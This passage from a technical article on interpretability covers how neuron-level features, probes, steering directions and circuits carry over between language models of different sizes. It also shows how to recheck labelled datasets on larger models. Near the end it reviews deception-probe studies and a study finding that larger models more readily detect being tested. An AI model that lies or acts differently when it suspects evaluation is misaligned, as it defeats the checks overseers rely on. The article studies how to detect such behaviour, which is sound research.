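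The power laws fit with R² values around 0.99, but each curve has only three to six model sizes, and a straight line can easily fit three points well by chance. The evidence is stronger because several pairs of families gave similar exponents, as did image models with up to 5 billion parameters. One image model, DINOv3, showed no clear trend, so size alone does not determine how many neurons recur. Its training puts extra constraints on the internal representations, which the researchers suspect changed how its neurons developed.

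### Cleaner and more specialised neurons

Dravid and colleagues then tested whether recurring neurons become more selective in larger models. For language models, they compared each neuron's output weights with the direction for every token in the vocabulary. They summarised each neuron's results with excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and high when a few values are far more extreme than the rest. A high value means the neuron's direct effect is concentrated on a small set of tokens. Average excess kurtosis rose with model size for recurring neurons in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, but stayed near zero for other neurons.

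For image models, researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most strongly activated a neuron and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. As models grew, the share of neurons with a single explanation rose among recurring neurons and fell among the others.

Recurring neurons also became more specialised. In larger Pythia models, their strongest activations came more often from code and mathematics and less often from general prose and conversation. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mixture of text, so differences in training data do not explain this shift. Random samples of other neurons showed no similar shift.

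One experiment shows how selective a recurring neuron can be. The researchers chose a JavaScript neuron in Pythia 6.9B using only its activations on general text. They then used its average activation to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages, where JavaScript made up about 6 per cent of the tokens. The neuron's F1 was 0.98. A non-recurring neuron from the same layer, whose strongest activations also appeared to be JavaScript, scored only 0.09, compared with 0.06 for a random selection. This second neuron responded to web code more broadly, including PHP. The experiment compared only one neuron of each kind.

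### A model of limited capacity

Dravid and colleagues explain both trends with a mathematical model in which a network has more features to represent than neurons. They rank features by how much each one helps to reduce the loss, and assume that the importance w of the feature at rank r is proportional to r^−β, with β greater than 1. Each feature also has an isolation score s, which compares its signal in its best neuron with the interference from everything else in that neuron. The network chooses the scores to

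maximise the sum of w × log(1 + s), while keeping the sum of s below κN

where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a very noisy signal helps more than further cleaning an already clear one. The best solution is

s = (r₀ / r)^β − 1 for ranks up to r₀, and 0 for all later ranks

The cut-off r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β), more slowly than N. Features before the cut-off have at least partly clean neurons, and features after it remain mixed together.

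A neuron recurs if its feature is isolated enough. Two networks may represent the same leading features, but they mix the less important ones in different ways. If a feature has the same isolation s in both, the expected correlation between its two neurons is s / (1 + s). The table shows the effect of increasing r₀ from 10 to 20 with β = 2, which takes a little over four times as many neurons.

| Feature's rank | Isolation, smaller network | Expected correlation | Isolation, larger network | Expected correlation |
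|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.99 | 399 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.75 | 15 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a match requires an isolation of at least 3, the number of recurring neurons doubles from five to ten. The fifth feature's neuron also becomes much cleaner. Because the total number of neurons more than quadruples, the recurring share falls by more than half.

The capacity model fills the gap in the quantization model because it allows a feature to be partly represented. A small network can represent the tenth feature in a mixture, while a larger one gives it a fairly clean neuron. A probe would then need fewer neurons in the larger network, as Gurnee and colleagues found for programming languages. But the capacity model cannot explain features that need more neurons in larger models, since its leading features only become cleaner. Those cases need another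 explanation, such as feature splitting.

The fitted power law is weak evidence for the capacity model. An exponent of 0.6 implies a β of about 1.7, but the researchers did not independently measure the importance of real features, so β can take whatever value fits. Their simulations recover the predicted exponents, but the researchers built the model's isolation scores into the artificial neurons. The simulations therefore show that the matching procedure can detect this structure, not that real networks have it. The growing selectivity of recurring neurons is stronger evidence because the model predicts it separately.

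### What happens to the other neurons?

The evidence that recurring neurons become cleaner is fairly strong. It comes from several model families and two quite different measures, and the shift towards code and mathematics is further evidence. But the vocabulary measure ignores what activates a neuron, and judging a neuron by the 20 images that activate it most strongly risks the interpretability illusion described earlier.

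It is less certain that the other neurons in language models remain mixed. Their low vocabulary scores show that they do not directly promote a small set of tokens, but a neuron that detects French and passes this information to later layers could also score near zero. A neuron with a clear meaning can also lack a match. If one model has a single neuron for capital letters and another has three more specific ones, at least two of the three will go unmatched.

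Cammarata's estimate that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function and the finding that a small and shrinking share of neurons recur across models could both be true, because most neurons could be interpretable but particular to one model. The image results are evidence against this explanation, since GPT-5.4 found a single explanation for fewer of the non-recurring neurons as models grew. For language models, no comparable test of what activates non-recurring neurons at different model sizes settles the question.

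Dravid and colleagues matched models of similar size, so their results do not show which neuron in a 7-billion-parameter model corresponds to a given neuron in a 160-million-parameter one, or whether several do. A researcher could apply the same matching to small and large models in one family, then check whether the small model's unmatched neurons correspond to sums of neurons in the large one. This would test whether neurons split as models grow, without relying on labels.

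## Reusing a feature dataset on a larger model

A researcher who has built a dataset for a small model will usually want to reuse it on a larger one. The labels, the indices of the selected neurons, the trained probe, and the conclusion that the model uses those neurons could all carry over from the first study. Only the labels apply to the larger model unchanged, though they may no longer match its neurons.

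### Neuron indices and probe weights

A neuron's index is its position in a list. If we swap two neurons in a layer, along with their rows of W_in, their entries in the bias and their columns of W_out, the layer computes the same output. A French neuron is therefore as likely to end up at position 111 as at position 112, and we can't infer what neuron 111 does in one model from what neuron 111 does in another.

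A trained probe has the same problem, because its weights multiply particular neurons. A probe on the whole residual stream cannot move directly either, since 512 weights cannot multiply 4,096 coordinates. Researchers get around this by running both models on the same text and fitting a matrix M and an offset c that predict the small model's activations from the large model's:

h_small ≈ M h_large + c

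If the old probe has weights w, its score is then approximately

w·h_small ≈ (Mᵀw)·h_large + w·c

so Mᵀw can serve as a probe for the larger model.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this method on three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters from different families. They fitted the maps on neutral sentences, then moved probes for truthfulness and positive sentiment from each model to the others. The moved probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. For example, if the target's own probe scored 0.97, the moved one would score between 0.88 and 0.93.

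Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, transferred probes between models of different sizes in the same family. A probe trained on Pythia 70M and transferred to Pythia 160M was about as accurate as one trained directly on the larger model, averaged over eight datasets. They also transferred SAE latents from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. Latents for sentence structure, such as one that fires on the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while latents for meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly. The researchers suggest that larger models may use much of their extra capacity to represent more specific meanings.

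Neither study transfers a neuron-level probe. Because the map mixes coordinates, a probe on one neuron in the small model would become a weighted sum of many neurons in the larger one. A transferred probe also estimates the score that the small model would have produced, so it is little help in finding distinctions that only the larger model makes.

### The conclusion about use

A researcher has to intervene on the larger model to claim that it uses a feature. Removing one French neuron had a clear effect in the smallest Pythia model and almost none in the largest, so a causal result at one model size doesn't reliably predict the result at another.

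Steering directions, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, provide some evidence on how well causal effects transfer. When Sadeghi and Becker moved these directions between models, the directions kept 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the target model's own directions. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the corresponding probe kept a larger share. The models may therefore be more alike in how a concept can be detected than in how it can be changed. But the maps between models fitted the labelled texts less well than neutral text, so part of the loss may come from the maps. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by criteria that Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance.

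Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, moved a direction across a much wider range of model sizes. The direction makes Qwen3-1.7B spend less time rechecking its work, and Vitenko mapped it to larger Qwen3 models, up to one with 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active on each token. It cut the number of generated tokens by 30 to 35 per cent on 400 mathematics questions at all four sizes tested, though accuracy on competition problems fell by 3 to 7 points. Vitenko had to fit a new map and choose a new steering strength for each model. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) similarly reports steering a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with vectors learned on a smaller one.

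### Moving circuits between models

A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses circuits in small models to predict circuits in larger ones. The components in these circuits are attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Llama-3 1B has 528 such components in total, and Llama-3 3B has 700.

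The method starts with a score for how important each component of the small model is to a task. A trained matrix converts these into scores for the larger model's components, and a sigmoid turns each score into a number m between 0 and 1. The researchers then run the larger model on an altered input, such as a question with the relevant detail changed, and set each component to

new activation = m × (activation on the original input) + (1 − m) × (activation on the altered input)

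They train the matrix to keep the output close to what it was on the original input while keeping most values of m small. To score the predicted circuit, they keep different numbers of its top components and average how much of the model's normal performance each set restores.

The table shows results for multiple-choice questions. "Direct" is a circuit found in the larger model without using the smaller one. The published recovery figure divides the transferred score by the direct score, but even an untrained matrix scores about 0.25. The last column subtracts this baseline from both scores.

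| Models | Untrained | Transferred | Direct | Published recovery | Recovery above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
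| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

Shao and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between Llama-3 models that are close in size, and is weaker for Qwen-2.5. In the best case, the small model's scores clearly contribute something, because scrambling them lowered the transferred score from 0.48 to 0.27. The effect of the size gap is less clear. The transferred score is about the same for all three Llama pairs, and recovery falls mainly because the direct method finds a much better circuit in the 8B model than in the 3B model. In Qwen-2.5, the pair with the widest size gap has the highest recovery.

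These results concern which components matter for a task. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so the block can stay important even if the roles of its neurons change. The experiments do not test whether a set of labels still fits.

### Two meanings of reuse

Gurnee and colleagues consider a finished dataset reusable on almost any model, but think it may be unreliable on a model of a different size. The labels remain true, since a French passage is still French when a larger model processes it. But different neurons in the larger model may respond to different kinds of French text, which the labels do not distinguish.

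Gurnee and colleagues want to reuse datasets to find out whether different models learn the same features. Suppose one neuron matches a label in a small model and none does in a larger model. The larger model may have lost the feature, or it may represent the same information in narrower categories, and the best neuron's score is not enough to tell which.

Labels based on a model's own behaviour may be wrong for another model, which is why *H-Neurons* needed new labels for each one. Sadeghi and Becker asked three models the same 4,000 questions and, for each model, labelled each question by whether any of that model's six answers was correct. Cohen's kappa for agreement between models was 0.56 to 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Reusing one model's labels on another would therefore mislabel many questions.

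### Tokens and architecture

A correct label must also be attached to the right token. Pythia's tokenizer encodes "Harvard" as a single token after a space, but as "Har" and "vard" without one. Another model's tokenizer may split the word elsewhere or keep it whole. Some labels stored by token number will then end up on the wrong text.

Storing each label as a range of characters avoids this. The researcher can run the new tokenizer and label every token within the range, with a fixed rule for tokens that cross its edge. If the original probe used the last token of a name, the new probe should use the name's last token under the new tokenizer.

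A new tokenizer can also change the balance of a dataset. Suppose the positive examples are 50 abbreviations, 30 code constants and 20 shouted words, each one token long. If the new tokenizer splits only the constants, into four tokens each, their share of the positive tokens rises from 30 to 63 per cent (120 of 190). Averaging over the tokens in each word, or giving each word the same total weight, would restore the original balance.

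What counts as a neuron depends on the architecture. For example, neurons in gated models may have differently shaped activations from those in ungated models. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of a layer's MLP blocks, called experts, so a neuron in an unused expert has no activation on that token. Recording the missing value as zero makes the neuron look like a detector for whatever sends tokens to its expert, so the researcher should record which experts each token used.

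### When one neuron becomes three

A hypothetical dataset contains 1,000 tokens in capital letters: 500 abbreviations, 300 code constants and 200 shouted words. In a small model, one neuron responds to all three kinds. It fires on 950 of these tokens and 50 others, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.95.

Suppose a larger model has a separate neuron for each type, an example of neuron splitting. Each neuron detects 95 per cent of its own type and none of the other two, with a precision of 0.95.

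| Neurons | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviations | 475 | 25 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.63 |
| Code constants | 285 | 15 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.44 |
| Shouting | 190 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.190 | 0.32 |
| All three | 950 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.95 |

A one-neuron probe for capital letters scores 0.95 on the smaller model but only 0.63 on the larger one. The larger model detects capital letters just as well, but it also distinguishes three reasons for using them. Using a three-neuron probe brings the score back to 0.95.

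The size of the drop depends on the dataset. If the commonest type makes up a share s of the positives, the best single neuron has a recall of 0.95s, so

F1 = 1.9s / (1 + s)

| Share of the commonest type | Best single neuron | All three neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 70% | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

When 90 per cent of the all-capitals examples are abbreviations, the larger model's best neuron scores 0.90. A researcher could easily report that the larger model also has an all-capitals neuron, only slightly less accurate than the smaller model's, even though this neuron never fires on constants or shouted words.

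Scoring each type of positive separately reveals the split. If 40 of the 1,000 positives are shouted words, a true all-capitals neuron should fire on about 38 of them, while the abbreviation neuron fires on none. Forty examples are enough to distinguish the two neurons, even though they barely affect the overall F1.

The old negatives can cause another error. They may include lower-case words to rule out a neuron that fires on everything, but few lower-case abbreviations, such as "etc" or "approx". Suppose the larger model's neuron responds to abbreviations in any case. If we add 500 lower-case abbreviations to the negatives and it fires on 475 of them, its precision drops from 0.95 to 0.49. These examples may have seemed unnecessary for the small model because its neuron did respond to capital letters.

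### One dataset at several sizes

Several studies have used the same labelled data, or the same method of collecting it, on models of different sizes. Most train a new probe for each model, and most use whole activation vectors. Using whole vectors makes splitting hard to detect, because a probe that reads every coordinate can add up three specific neurons and score just as well.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested deception probes on four sizes of Gemma 3. One dataset paired factual questions with instructions to answer honestly or falsely, a second contained role-play that called for lying, and a third contained answers that contradicted the model's estimated beliefs. Kumar also told the models to answer in eight unusual styles, such as a pirate's or a poet's. The table gives the probes' AUROC.

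| Training data | Test data | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Factual questions | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Factual questions | Same task, eight styles (mean) | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |
| Role-play | Contradicted beliefs | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |

The ordinary test shows no change with model size, while the other two rows change a great deal. A researcher who trained a probe on role-play and tested it at 4B could conclude that the data produces a general lie detector, but at 27B the same procedure produces a probe that usually ranks the examples the wrong way round.

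Kumar then added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The new probes scored 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B, which Kumar takes as proof that the weakness at larger sizes came entirely from narrow training data. But Kumar also chose a new layer for the 27B model. At that layer, even the probe trained without the extra styles averaged about 0.92 across all eight styles, so most of the improvement at 27B came with the change of layer. Kumar could not have used the original test to choose the layer, because the probe already scored almost perfectly on it.

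Some "deceptive" labels may also be wrong, since the model may have answered correctly in 29 to 41 per cent of those examples despite the instruction to lie. The probes scored these examples as highly as successful lies, which suggests that they detect the instruction more than the deception. More diverse data would not fix this if the labels still recorded the instruction rather than the model's answer.

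*DePass* (2025) trained truth classifiers on two datasets for Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy often exceeded 90 per cent in the middle and later layers. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) is closer to a study of single neurons, because each value vector is the column of W_out that contains one neuron's output weights. Its method performed better in larger models of the same family. This shows that larger models still have neurons useful for detecting truth, but not that each one covers the same kinds of true statement as those in smaller models.

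*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used 203 examples from an earlier study, unchanged, on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers built a probe from the mean difference between activations in test and deployment settings, then applied it to 400 other prompts. AUROC was further from 0.5 in larger models, which the researchers interpret as greater awareness of being tested.

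Another possible explanation is that the dataset, which comes from a study of a single 70-billion-parameter model, suits large models better than small ones. Several choices also make the trend look cleaner than it is. Scoring probes by distance from 0.5 treats an AUROC of 0.3 the same as one of 0.7, though the two probes rank the examples in opposite orders. The comparison uses each model's best layer, and larger models usually have more layers to choose from. It also excludes the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend. In GPT-OSS-20B, changing only the chat template (the markers placed around a user's message) substantially changed the best score, so models can receive different inputs even when the labelled text is the same.

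*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether probes could identify which of several items in a prompt belonged with the one being asked about. Probe accuracy was near chance in Pythia 160M and 410M, but reached 0.65 to 0.71 in models with at least 1 billion parameters. A dataset that seems useless on a small model may therefore work on a larger one.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses a much larger experimental grid. The researchers trained two kinds of probe on six labelled datasets, including truth and general harm, with between 32 and 1 million labels. They ran every combination on 20 models, including three sizes of Ministral-3 and two of OLMo-3, and studied further models with up to 48 billion parameters. This design can help show how many labels a probe needs at each model size, which is a different question from whether the labels still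 match single neurons.

The largest models in these comparisons have 70 billion parameters. For ordinary features and individual neurons, Gurnee and colleagues tested models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. *H-Neurons* included models with up to 70 billion, but used new labels for each model.

None of these studies reports how much a researcher loses by reusing an old dataset. Measuring this would require two datasets for the same feature and the same large model, one old and one rebuilt for that model:

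reuse loss = F1 with the rebuilt dataset − F1 with the old dataset

Both probes should use the same number of neurons and the same amount of training data. The researcher should score them on a new test set and report results separately for each type of positive example. Comparing two model sizes on the old dataset cannot isolate this loss, because the models differ in many other ways.

### Checking a dataset again

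Before using an old dataset on a larger model, a researcher should repeat the parts of the original study that depend on the model.

1. **Align the tokens.** Transfer the labels by character position, check the chat template, and read a sample of labelled tokens by hand. If the labels depend on the model's answers, generate and label new answers.

2. **Choose the layer again and vary k.** Train probes with one, two, three and more neurons, up to a few hundred. Use validation data that includes varied topics and styles, because many layers may look perfect on a narrow set. Run the small model through the same code, so that a mistake in the new setup does not look like an effect of size.

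3. **Score each type of positive.** Report the recall of every selected neuron on every known type. Then read the positives that the best neuron misses, since the larger model may divide them in a way that nobody labelled.

4. **Collect new negatives.** Run the selected neurons on ordinary text, and sample from both their strong and moderate activations. Label these examples, add some to the training data, and keep the rest for testing. Estimate precision on a separate natural sample, because a test set made only of examples that activate the neurons would have too many false alarms.

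5. **Repeat the interventions.** Follow the earlier order of checks, with random neurons from the larger model as the comparison. Measure the effect on each type of positive separately. If removing the abbreviation neuron raises the loss on abbreviations by 8 per cent and changes nothing else, the average over a dataset that is half abbreviations rises by only about 4 per cent, and the neuron could seem half as important as it is.

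The results then suggest what to do with the dataset:

| Result in the larger model | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron scores well on every type and on the new negatives | The label still fits | Keep the dataset, and test use separately |
| One neuron scores badly, several score well, and each finds a different type | The neurons are more specific than the label | Replace the label with one for each type |
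| One neuron scores badly, several score well, and all fire on the same positives | Superposition or composition | Keep the label, and examine what else activates each neuron |
| One neuron scores well overall but misses a rare type | A split hidden by an unbalanced dataset | Add examples of the rare type and score it separately |
| Recall stays high but precision drops on the new negatives | The neuron responds to something broader or different | Add the new negatives and search again |
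| Even a probe on the whole layer fails | Misaligned labels, the wrong layer, or a feature that a linear probe cannot read | Check the tokens on the small model, then try other layers |
| Prediction succeeds but removing the neurons has no effect | The model does not use them, or others can replace them | Switch them on where the feature is absent, and remove larger groups |
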